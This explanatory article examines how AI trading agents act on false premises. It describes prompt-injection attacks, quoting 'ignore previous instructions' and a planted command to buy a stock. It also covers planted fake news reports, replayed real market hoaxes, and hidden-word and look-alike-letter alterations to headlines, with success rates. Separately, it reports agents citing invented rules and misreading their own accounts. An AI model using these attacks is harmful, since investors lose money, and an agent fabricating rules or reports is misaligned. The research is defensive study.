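# How AI trading agents can check news and market data before they trade

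## What a trading agent reads before it places an order

A trading agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads market information and decides on orders that ordinary software then places. Computers have traded on exchanges for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules to numbers such as prices and volumes. A language model can also read news stories, company annual reports and threads on investors' forums, and follow instructions in plain English. Much of this text comes from strangers, and some of it is false. An agent that sells shares because of a false report has usually done what its owner asked, so preventing the sale requires checking the report before the order goes out.

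### Who uses trading agents

Retail brokers opened their platforms to these programs in 2026. Robinhood (2026), a US broker that serves private investors through an app, did so on 27 May. Customers could connect an outside AI model to a separate account, which held only the money they put there, and let it trade shares. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model call on outside services. In late September the company added its own agents to the app for all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user could choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The user then types instructions, which can be a simple order for $200 of Ford stock or can set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades if certain conditions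 hold.

The settings determine whether a person sees the order before it is placed. The comparison site Finder reports that Robinhood's in-app agents require approval by default. Approval is optional for outside agents, and some customers do not have the feature yet.

More than 150,000 Robinhood customers, or about one in 200, had opened accounts for outside agents by late September. Roberts adds that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That figure may include more than trades, because finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) describes the same number as uses of Robinhood's tools, which include looking up a price or a balance. About 200 a day per account would be an extraordinary number of trades but an unremarkable number of lookups for a program that runs all day.

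eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, and so does Webull. The arrangements differ a good deal, although all the platforms that Finder compared leave the risk of a bad decision with the customer. Coinbase gives the agent an isolated sub-account with caps on the size of a trade. Webull's connection leads straight to the customer's main brokerage account.

Other people build an agent themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania who spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he thought about risk, entry signals and position sizes. He then gave it $100,000 of pretend money in a simulated account at Alpaca, an automated trading platform. After he tuned it, the agent returned about 7% in 30 days, against 4.5% for the S&P 500, with falls of as much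 as 22% along the way. Nesler published the code and advises against trusting it with real money. Similar agents can also place real trades through a broker. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* documents one that keeps live orders off until the user enables them and caps each order at $25 by default.

### From prices and news to an order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies and describes the usual design as a loop. The agent takes in market information, draws on a memory of earlier decisions and their results, reasons its way to an action and passes it on for execution. The outcome then feeds into the next round. The memory can be notes on the current task, a store of past material that the program searches by similarity of meaning, or an ordinary database.

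A small example makes the loop easier to follow. For their experiments Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built an agent from about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024. They write its decision on a given day as

π(m, x) = (a, q, tp, sl)

The agent, π, takes two inputs. The first, m, is a snapshot of the market with the day's opening, high, low and closing prices, the trading volume, and technical indicators, which are numbers that software computes from past prices, such as moving averages. The second, x, is text, which can include news, social media posts, analyst commentary and fundamentals, which are facts about a business like those companies report in their official filings. The agent outputs an action a (buy, sell or hold), a whole number of shares q, and two prices at which to close the trade later, one to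 take a profit (tp) and one to limit a loss (sl).

The model receives all of this as one page of text, which opens by describing the model as a disciplined trader who follows trends. Its instructions are to lean towards buying when the price is above its 20-day and 50-day averages, and towards selling or cutting back when the price is below them. The page also includes the news as free text, the current position, the indicators, the available cash and the largest quantity the agent may trade. Nothing on the page is labelled with the reliability of its source. The model must answer in a fixed, machine-readable format and include one to three sentences of reasoning.

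This agent is simpler and older than what Robinhood's customers now use. Wang and Saxena argue that an agent should be fast, because an advantage from news fades within seconds or minutes, and cheap, because a private investor may run it over many stocks. Their argument has some merit, since Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper of its OpenAI models, free until the end of the year, and many customers will presumably start with it. Still, the result is for GPT-4o-mini and may not hold for other models.

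In a live account, the agent collects its inputs through separate tool calls. Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* lists the tools an outside agent can call. One returns the shares in the account, with quantities and what the customer paid for them. Another returns real-time prices and the previous close for up to 20 stocks. Before placing an order, the agent can simulate it to check for warnings. After the agent places the order, Robinhood executes it, and the agent can look up the result.

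None of the listed tools supplies news, yet Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests that customers ask their agents to look at "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes" when they evaluate a stock. The broker supplies the quotes, but an outside agent has to get news and sentiment from a web search or a data feed its owner has connected. Nothing in Robinhood's description suggests that the simulated order tests the agent's reasons for the trade.

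Researchers have written little about the last step, executing the order. The review by Xia and colleagues includes 80 systems whose tradable actions were tested in a real or simulated market. Researchers reported how orders would execute for 47 of them. Most of what researchers know about false information therefore concerns the decision to trade rather than what happens between that decision and the completed trade.

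### The premises of a single sale

Suppose an agent holds 300 shares in a company. One morning it reads that police arrested the chief executive overnight, and it sells all 300. The sale has several premises, which are statements of fact that a particular trade depends on.

| Premise | Where the agent got it |
|---|---|
| The event: police arrested a chief executive | A post in the news feed |
| The company: the person runs the firm whose shares the agent holds | The wording of the post, or its place in the feed |
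| The time: it happened last night | The date on the post, or the word "overnight" |
| The price: the shares still trade near yesterday's close | The broker's quote |
| The holding: the account contains 300 shares | The broker's record of positions |

An agent that plans to sell 300 shares of a company after reading about an arrest there could be wrong about the news, the share price or its own holdings, even if it is right about the other two. The arrest may be real but concern a firm with a similar name, or it may have happened three years ago and resurfaced on a website that shows today's date. The price may have dropped by 15% before the agent read anything, too early for the sale to avoid the loss. An earlier order may have gone through and left the agent with 200 shares when it still counts 300. Robinhood warns customers that agents may act on "incomplete or outdated information".

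The sources differ in quality. The price and the holding come from the broker, which keeps those records, but the event, the company and the time may all depend on one post by an unknown author. Even the company's identity can be less certain than it appears. In experiments by Wang and Saxena, the two most effective false reports referred only to "this company" or "the firm", and the agent took the name from the slot in the feed where the report appeared.

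The sale also depends on the belief that the shares will fall once the news spreads. That is a forecast, so nobody can look it up. Checking premises doesn't test forecasts, so an agent can still lose money even when all its premises are true.

### Why defences against prompt injection miss a false report

Developers already defend AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants new instructions in text the agent will read. For example, the attacker might write on a web page that any AI reading it should disregard its owner and buy a certain stock. Some developers train the model to distinguish its owner's instructions from the material it processes. Others monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from its task, or search incoming text for phrases like "ignore previous instructions".

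These defences would miss the report of the arrest because it contains no instruction. The agent sells because its owner told it to treat news as evidence and act on it. A drift detector would not flag the sale, because the agent is still doing its task. Wang and Saxena call this kind of attack information injection, in which someone places false but ordinary-looking information among the things an agent reads, without giving it any instruction. The attacker in their study can only post in public places such as X or Reddit, and knows neither the model nor its prompt.

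Even a better filter cannot distinguish a true report of an arrest from an invented one with the same wording if it sees only the text of one item, so blocking the fake would also block the real report. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) limits this argument to text-only filters and to fakes that resemble real reports in whatever features the filter uses. Such filters may still catch clumsy fakes. To detect a competent one, the agent needs something beyond the text, such as the item's provenance (the record of who first published it, when, and through which channels it arrived) or corroboration from a source that did not get the claim from the first source. Wang and Saxena looked for both in 15 published designs and found none that combines them.

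The two kinds of attack are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. One of the templates in *Fake News, Real Crashes* opens by telling the agent to consider only the evidence that follows. A defence against prompt injection might catch that opening because it is a sort of instruction, but the plain report of an arrest has no such opening.

### How to measure a check's mistakes

A check on premises can let a false one through, or it can block a true one.

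To measure the first error, researchers run the agent on ordinary data and record its decision as the baseline. Then they plant a false item in the same data and run the agent several more times. The attack success rate is the share of these runs in which the planted item changes the decision from the baseline. Researchers can repeat the trial with a check in place to measure how often the attack still succeeds.

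Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the number of shares. They ignore small movements in the two closing prices, since those vary a little from run to run anyway. To rule out chance, they repeated the decision 150 times with nothing planted, and it never changed.

Under this definition, an attack can fail against the agent with the 300 shares even if the agent believes the false report. In one of their trials, agents that already owned a stock chose to sell it even without the false reports. The reports didn't change that decision, so every attack counted as a failure. A success rate of zero in such a case reflects the baseline decision and isn't evidence that the agent doubted the report.

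The false positive rate measures the second error. It is the share of genuine items, or of decisions based on them, that a check wrongly blocks. Neither rate means much alone. A check that discards all news, for example, reduces the success rate of planted news to zero but also blocks every true report. Wang and Saxena therefore want researchers to compare checks at the same false positive rate and to publish the full curve showing how the two rates change as a check becomes stricter.

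Even a low false positive rate can be expensive, because most news is genuine. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 genuine items for every planted one, and its check wrongly blocks 5% of them. It loses 50 true items for each hoax it has a chance to stop. Most of the 50 would never have led to a trade, but one may report a real arrest. Wang and Saxena's procedure may miss such mistakes, because it counts false positives on the ordinary feeds behind the baseline decisions. Those feeds probably contain so few true reports as dramatic as an arrest that a check could block them all and still score well.

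## False premises that arise without an attacker

A trading agent can act on a false premise even when every source it reads is accurate. The model may invent a fact or omit a caveat that changes what a fact means. It may also read a list of prices backwards, rely on an outdated note, or be wrong about what its own account holds.

### Invented facts

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although its sources do not support it. Xia and colleagues point out that a trading agent can act on a hallucination and lose money before anyone checks it.

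Language models sometimes invent a single number. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper of Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. One answer used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data. Another turned a description of a firm as "overvalued" into a price-to-earnings ratio of exactly 22. The models also attached real figures to the wrong company, such as the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG in an analysis of Amadeus IT Group. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because the rates depend so heavily on the prompt and the model. They saw fewer errors as the models improved over the ten months, but some errors persisted.

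*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) gives a rough count of unsupported reasoning by two unnamed models that made 52 weekly decisions on a US share index, Bitcoin and Ether. The models saw only prices, volumes, their own portfolio and feedback on earlier trades. A program flagged explanations that this material could not support, such as those that referred to outside events or contradicted the direction of prices. It flagged one model in 18 of the 52 weeks when a separate program limited the model's risk, and in 23 weeks without those limits. It flagged the other model in 3 and 10 weeks, respectively. These counts include more than false premises, because the program also flagged high confidence based on weak evidence. No human reviewers had confirmed the flagging program's labels.

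Agents can also invent rules. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a market in which 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. All the agents ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. In tests before the launch, 57% of decisions to sell cited a rule that nobody had written, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". After the developers removed legal-sounding wording from the prompt, told the model that its past decisions were not precedents, and forbade invented rules, the share fell to 3%.

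The problem was more persistent in the live market. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report that the share of trades with fabrications fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over the three weeks. When agents decided to watch the market instead of trading, the share stayed between 41% and 54%. The developers kept the prompt fixed throughout, so prompt changes can't explain the fall among trades.

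### What a summary leaves out

Agents often work from summaries of long company reports. A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such summaries change an investment decision.

Lee and colleagues collected 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer questions. All were from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini summarized each text in less than 5% of its original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the full text or the summary and estimated the probabilities of a bearish, neutral and bullish view. These labels correspond loosely to sell, hold and buy, although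 the models placed no orders. The researchers averaged three readings of each text and took the most likely label as the decision. They counted a flip when the summary led to a different label from the full text.

Models sometimes give different answers to the same text, so the researchers also had them reread the full text and counted how often the label changed.

| Material | Flips on rereading the full text | Flips on reading the summary |
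|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports | 7.0% | 31.5% |
| Earnings calls | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Summarising therefore added about 24 percentage points of flips for the reports and 19 for the calls.

Missing caveats explain part of this. Lee and colleagues split each text into single facts and separated the headline results from the facts that qualify them, such as comparisons, caveats and offsetting bad news. Qualifying facts made up 25% of the quarterly reports but only 9% of the summaries. On a Lockheed Martin call, for example, management said the opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, was fluid and that they could not yet quantify it. An agent that reads only about the opportunity may well be too optimistic, even though everything it read is true.

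The researchers then put the missing qualifying facts back into summaries that had flipped a decision. For the quarterly reports, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. The difference was smaller for earnings calls. Most decisions stayed flipped, so the missing facts are probably not the whole explanation. Summaries of the same document by two different models also led to different decisions about a quarter of the time.

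A flip doesn't prove that the summary led to the worse decision, since the decision based on the full text may itself be wrong. But Lee and colleagues also tried the summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. Their figures imply that ordinary summaries weakened the correlation between forecasts and actual returns by about an eighth, so the summaries evidently lost some useful information.

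### Misreading order and time

In Alpha Arena, a trading contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes an error in the trial runs. The early prompts listed market data newest first, but several models read it as oldest first, even though notes in the prompt explained the order.

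A model that reads a list of prices in the wrong order can mistake a rise for a fall. One of the contest's published prompts lists ten Bitcoin prices at three-minute intervals, which climb from $107,726.50 to $107,982.50. If the list put the newest price first and a model read it as oldest first, the model would mistake the rise for a $256 drop. Nof1 solved the problem by listing the oldest figure first. It did not publish a count of the errors, and newer models may make fewer.

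Mismatched dates cause similar errors. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found an answer that combined a company's 2025 earnings per share with its 2024 share price. Even if both numbers are correct, the resulting ratio doesn't describe the company at any point in time.

Sometimes the software around the model mislabels the time. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on several Claude models, with pretend money and live market prices. The agent submitted one order at 16:27 on a Monday, after the US market had closed, and the order filled at 09:34 on Tuesday. The software displayed the submission time as if it were the time of the trade, so the operator thought the trade had happened 17 hours earlier than it did. An agent that read the same entry on Monday night would have counted shares it did not yet own. Zhang and Li have since given the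 two times separate labels everywhere, including in the agent's instructions and long-term memory.

### Memory that has gone stale

An agent can keep relying on its notes after the facts in them have changed. After DX Terminal Pro, the same laboratory ran a platform on which users created their own agents to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, mostly with pretend money and mostly on the model Qwen3.7-plus. Barton and colleagues found that one agent had run 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and was still citing its text three weeks later.

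Two-thirds of the platform's 77,269 memory operations were meant to condense an agent's notes, but 40% of those made the notes longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less. The correlation was weak, at −0.2, and agents that are losing money may have more to write about.

A change can undermine notes that never mention it, and these are harder to correct than notes about the thing that changed. If a chief executive resigns, for instance, an old note about the acquisition she was planning becomes doubtful. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such effects, using 400 scenarios from everyday life. The models struggled to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories, and they often accepted a question's outdated assumptions. None of the scenarios involved trading, so the results show a general weakness but not how often a trading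 agent would err.

Agents can also misread plans they wrote themselves. In one of Nof1's runs, a small Qwen 3 model bought at 4,463.70 and planned to sell after a gain of 0.5%, but it recorded the target price as 4,477.47 instead of about 4,486. The model later noticed that the numbers did not match, hesitated, and held the position without taking the profit.

### Errors about the agent's own account

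On 22 February 2026, an agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on X a gift worth about $300 and instead sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency. Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built the agent, published his explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash.

Pash had given the agent an X account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, or roughly 52 million tokens. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money. Then a malformed tool call made its conversation impossible to load, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent's files survived, but none mentioned the 52 million tokens. The agent read transcripts of its old conversations and resumed the habit, but it did not recover what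 it had known about the wallet.

The next person to beg asked for 4 SOL, then worth about $320 in cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of its token, then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them.

The balance was correct, but the agent was wrong about where the tokens had come from. It could have found the mistake by comparing the balances before and after the purchase, or by checking the quantity in the purchase record.

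Reports disagree about the cause. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* blames a coding error that made the agent send about 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439. ChainCatcher traces the decimal-error explanation to a user on X and presents it alongside Pash's account. Pash's explanation, which SolanaFloor also follows, is more convincing, because an error of three decimal places would empty the wallet only if it happened to hold 1,000 times the intended gift. Finder and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) blame a misread request, but by Pash's account the agent bought roughly the right amount, so it had understood the request.

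Reports of the loss also differ. The agent's own post, quoted by ForkLog, put it at a quarter of a million dollars, while the OECD gives $441,000 and Pash about $450,000. There were too few buyers for the recipient to get any of these sums, and Finance Magnates reports that he could sell only about $40,000 worth.

All four of AllPath's live strategies spent days marked as drafts, so no program was monitoring them and their stop-losses, the rules for selling if the price falls too far, were inactive. Every screen showed the strategies as normal. On another occasion, the broker's system returned a success code without an order number. AllPath logged the order as submitted and used up five single-use trading rules on trades that never took place. Both problems passed every automatic check before the operator found them by hand. False reports of success may be common. In one series of tests by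 Barton and colleagues, 14.9% of tool calls failed although the connection reported success.

AllPath's nightly review, which runs on Claude Opus 5, caught one error of this kind. A strategy for Nvidia shares set its position cap to 12, meaning 12%, in a file where 20% was written as 0.2. Read as a fraction, 12 allows a position twelve times the size of the account, so the cap could never take effect.

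An agent can also have the right numbers and misunderstand what they mean. Nof1's early prompts used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. Models sometimes guessed the meaning correctly and sometimes could not decide what to do. In tests before DX Terminal Pro launched, agents saw one token's price collapse as the market eliminated it, and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. They had not accounted for the payout due to holders. Barton and colleagues fixed this by explaining the payout in the prompt before showing the crash.

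### Comparing the agent's statement with the record

In most of these cases an accurate record existed, and the error arose after the agent or its software had read it, so restricting the agent to trustworthy sources would not have helped. The company report that lost its caveats in the summary was genuine, and so was Lobstar Wilde's balance. A check has to compare the agent's statement with the original record: the passage in the report, the broker's list of completed trades, or the current strategy file. The agent's own summary or memory may already contain the error, so the check can't rely on it.

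Asking the model to correct itself is not enough either. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw a model admit that its figure for a company's return on equity was wrong and then keep using it. They recommend requiring a source for every number, but warn that someone must check the sources, since models can invent those too.

Lee and colleagues tested one way of checking summaries against the original document. Two models each summarise a document, and an agent looks for claims on which the summaries differ, searches the original for relevant passages, and chooses the summary they support better. This reduced flips to 19.5% for quarterly reports and 19.9% for earnings calls. Much of the improvement came from the summaries themselves. Just telling GPT-5.4-mini to keep caveats and comparisons brought the rates down to 21.2% and 22.1%, and the further gain from the search was too small to distinguish from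 chance. Compared with rereading the full text, both methods still left about three times as many flips for quarterly reports and between three and four times as many for earnings calls. When the search cannot settle a disagreement, the commercial forecasting product keeps the original document.

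## How planted news changes an agent's trades

Comparing an agent's statements with the original record catches the agent's mistakes but not false information in the record, so an agent that quotes a hoax accurately passes the check. Several groups of researchers have fed false news to trading systems to measure how often it changes the systems' orders and how much money it costs their owners.

### False reports compared with injected instructions

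Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes*, published in October 2026, is the largest of these experiments and covers 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. They tested the small agent they had built around GPT-4o-mini. In the main test, they added one planted text at a time to the agent's news and compared its decision with the baseline. They tried 25 texts with false information and 20 with injected instructions, ten times each on every stock. The false information changed the decision in 62% of runs, and the injected instructions changed it in 14%.

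| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete false event, such as an arrest | 79% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Several supposed sources that agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A claim that opinion of the stock has shifted | 51% |
| Injected instructions of all kinds | 14% |

A quarter of the runs with instructions were attempts to make the agent misuse its tools, but this agent had no tools. Excluding those runs, the instructions succeeded 16% of the time, still only about a quarter of the rate for false information.

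Two of the false reports changed the decision every time. One was about a chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief who resigned after admitting inflated revenue. Repeating a test ten times on the same stock adds little information, so Wang and Saxena count this as 15 successes out of 15. With so small a count, the true rate could be as low as 78%.

Other headlines did not weaken the effect of a planted report. Wang and Saxena surrounded one with between 12 and 240 headlines, in 60 runs on three stocks, and the trading decision changed every time. But the extra headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the report, so a denial from the company might have countered it better.

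In another 990 runs, the researchers planted reports of 22 kinds of event. A rumour of export controls changed 87% of decisions, but a report of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, changed only 29%. Good news changed decisions more often than bad news did. A report of unexpectedly high earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a report of disappointing earnings changed 22%. The agent owned no shares in these runs, so good news could prompt it to buy, while bad news often left its decision to do nothing unchanged.

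Of the 543 decisions that the agent changed, 474 became the purchase or sale that the false report suggested. Most of the others were purchases that the agent cancelled after bad news.

### The agent's plan, its settings and the company named

The same planted texts work better on some stocks than on others. The success rate of false information ranged from 34% on Microsoft to 87% on Amazon, a wider spread than the table shows between techniques.

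Part of the reason is what the agent already planned to do. Its baseline decision was to hold (make no trade) on ten of the stocks and buy the other five. The fake indicator panels changed 91% of the hold decisions but only 12% of the planned purchases. Wang and Saxena's explanation is that a fake panel could not overturn a purchase that the genuine indicators on the agent's page already justified. A simpler explanation may be that the panels, as they describe them, suggest the price will rise, which gives an agent that already plans to buy no reason to change its decision.

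Reports of concrete events, such as the arrest, had the opposite pattern, changing every planned purchase but only 69% of hold decisions. So these figures partly measure whether a false report contradicted the agent's plan, not only how much the agent trusted the report.

The agent's instructions about risk also affected how often planted reports changed its decision. In 450 runs on five stocks, an aggressive version of the agent changed its decision 70% of the time and a conservative version 28%. Caution helped only on the three stocks where the agent planned no trade, and there the conservative version never changed its decision. On the two stocks it planned to buy, planted reports still succeeded in 70% of runs.

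The agent was much better at noticing which company a report was about. When a report named a different company from the one the agent was trading, the decision changed in only 7% of 378 runs. The decisions that changed were on Nvidia and, after news about Amazon, on Alphabet. Some of these changes may be sensible, since news about one large technology company is often relevant to another. Noticing the company protects the agent from false reports about other companies, but not from a false report that names the company it is trading, or one that names no company and leaves the agent to assume which is meant.

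### Signs of credibility

Wang and Saxena also changed the wording of some successful reports, one feature at a time. In its original form, the report of the arrest changed every decision. It changed none after they removed either the mention of a source, such as federal investigators, or urgent words, such as "breaking". Adding a hedge, such as saying the reports were unconfirmed, cut success by 60–80%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds more to surface signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

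If that is right, filters would have trouble telling planted news from real breaking news, which has the same features. But the evidence is thin. Wang and Saxena tested each report on a single stock, with five runs for each wording, and used a setting that makes the model's answers nearly repeatable. A drop from 100% to 0% may therefore reflect little more than one changed answer. They also treated a mention of a trading halt as a source, but a halt is a separate fact about the market, so deleting it also weakens the claim.

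Nor does a hedge reliably stop a report. Their sample takeover rumour describes itself as unconfirmed, and takeover rumours still changed 78% of decisions.

### Larger models and labelled items

Wang and Saxena repeated part of the test on GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o-mini, and on GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers. They used five of the most successful texts, including the reports of the arrest and the resignation, three times each on five stocks.

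| Planted text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest and resignation | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Invented indicator panel | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several supposed sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Shift in opinion | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| All five texts | 65% | 44% | 45% |

Wang and Saxena suggest that GPT-4o ignored the indicator panel because it detected that the panel conflicted with the genuine indicators. If so, GPT-5 should have done at least as well, but the panel changed 60% of its decisions. The test used only one panel and five stocks, so the differences may depend more on the trades each model would have made without the panel than on how well it detects contradictions.

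For the two stocks in which GPT-5 had no position, it never acted on the reports of the arrest and the resignation. For the other three, which it already held, the same reports changed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs.

In all these tests, the planted text appeared in a separate block labeled as adversarial. Because no attacker would add such a label, Wang and Saxena also presented 12 of their most successful event reports as ordinary headlines at the top of the news. Each figure below comes from 108 runs on three stocks.

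| Model | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the planted reports when they were labelled, but not when the label was removed. The unlabelled reports also appeared at the beginning of the news instead of the end, so the label may not account for the whole difference. The rates are probably higher than for a typical hoax, because Wang and Saxena chose the 12 reports for their success against GPT-4o-mini. A developer who tests an agent only with labelled fakes could badly misjudge it. GPT-5 was tested only with labelled texts, so its 45% rate may be too low.

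### Four real hoaxes

A month earlier, in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena had tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model already held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil, which it had either just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. The share price had moved between −6% and +6% in the last five minutes.

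In half the cases, the model also saw one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of these cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. They nearly always sold the entire holding. Without the report, Luna never traded, but DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes sold after a price fall, so they might have made a few of their sales anyway. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the report was about a lowered forecast or the chief executive's resignation.

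Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, each under the name of its original source. They adapted the Emulex press release to the company whose shares the model held. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet about White House explosions from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
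| False report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake tweet from the drug maker Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares, as an owner would want, in 318 of 324 decisions on the two reports of explosions, and in 307 of those answers it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But it did not ask for confirmation consistently enough to avoid selling after the press release or most of the unsourced reports about the SEC. The difference may be that the press release and the SEC reports concerned the company Luna had invested in, while the explosions were reported in or near Washington. The experiment did not test this explanation.

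The original 2013 tweet said that Barack Obama was injured. For the figures in the table, Wang and Saxena changed the name to "the President". Gemini sold in 96% of cases with that change, but in only 28% when they left the name in. In 98 of the 116 answers in which it did not sell, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognised the hoax from its training because of the name, rather than judged the claim implausible. Famous hoaxes are therefore a poor test of how a model will treat a new one.

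### Does a missing source protect the agent?

The two studies appear to disagree, though their experiments differed in almost every respect. In the October study, removing the source from a report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. In the September study, a report that never had a source led models to sell in 77% to 100% of cases.

| | October: arrest without its source | September: SEC investigation |
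|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Shares held | None | 300 |
| Sample | 5 runs on one stock | 162 answers per model, on three stocks |
| Presentation | Labelled as adversarial | Ordinary headline |
| Result | No decisions changed | 77–100% sold |

Share ownership probably explains much of the gap. An agent that owns 300 shares can avoid a loss by selling them, whereas an agent that owns none can safely ignore bad news. In the October study, GPT-5 ignored the arrest and the resignation when it did not hold the stock, but often acted on them when it did. GPT-4o-mini's results also fit this explanation, since it changed only 29% of its decisions in response to an SEC investigation when it held no shares.

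Ownership can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini reacted to the full report of the arrest without owning any shares. Perhaps the source and the urgent wording determine whether an agent acts when it has little other reason to, and matter less when it has money at stake. But the models, the prompts and the label could also have produced the difference. To find out, someone would have to give one model 300 shares and show it the same report with and without a source.

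GPT-4o-mini's results for agents that already held a stock can't settle the question, because those agents sold even without false news. Until someone runs the missing test, the September result deserves more weight because it draws on far more answers from newer models and covers stock owners, who have the most to lose from a false alarm. Developers should not assume that an agent will disregard a report just because no one vouches for it.

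### Changes to genuine news

An attacker can alter a real headline instead of inventing an event. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested two alterations in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* that people reading the page would not see. One replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, so that the software no longer recognises the company. The other adds negative words that a web browser hides but the model still reads. Both require more access than posting on social media does, but a rogue editor at a news site would have that access.

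The language model in the system Rizvani and colleagues attacked has a smaller role than it would in a trading agent. It only matches headlines to companies and scores their tone, and fixed rules combine that score with a price forecast to decide on trades. The system traded ten large US stocks with $1 million of simulated money for 14 months from February 2024, and returned 19.2% with genuine headlines. In each test, the researchers altered the headlines about one stock on one day, reran the whole period and compared the return with 19.2%. They repeated this for every stock and every day with news.

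With FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, the system failed to recognise the company in 99% of the headlines with swapped letters. The swaps lowered the 14-month return by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the hidden words lowered it by 3.2. In the worst case, one day of altered headlines about Tesla lowered the return by 17.7 points, nearly the entire profit. In the best case, altered headlines about Nvidia raised it by 4.6 points.

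These averages are surprisingly large. A version of the system that read no news returned 7.9%, so all the headlines over 14 months added about 11 percentage points. Yet losing one company's headlines for a single day lowered the return by about a third of that. One changed trade alters the money available for the next, so the effect continues through the simulation. The losses probably reflect this system's sensitivity to any disturbance as well as the harm from the altered news.

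Swapped letters affected some models more than others. They moved the return by an average of 0.5 points, up or down, when the system used OpenAI's o3, 2.0 points with GPT-5 and 3.8 points with Gemini Pro 1.5.

Ordinary software can remove some of these alterations, but not a plausible false report. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that turns the Cyrillic letters back into Latin ones before the model reads the headline. It undid all their substitutions in less than a tenth of a second per headline. It would miss look-alikes not on its list, and some of those are hard to replace safely. For example, a vertical bar can pass for a lower-case L, but genuine headlines also use it as a divider.

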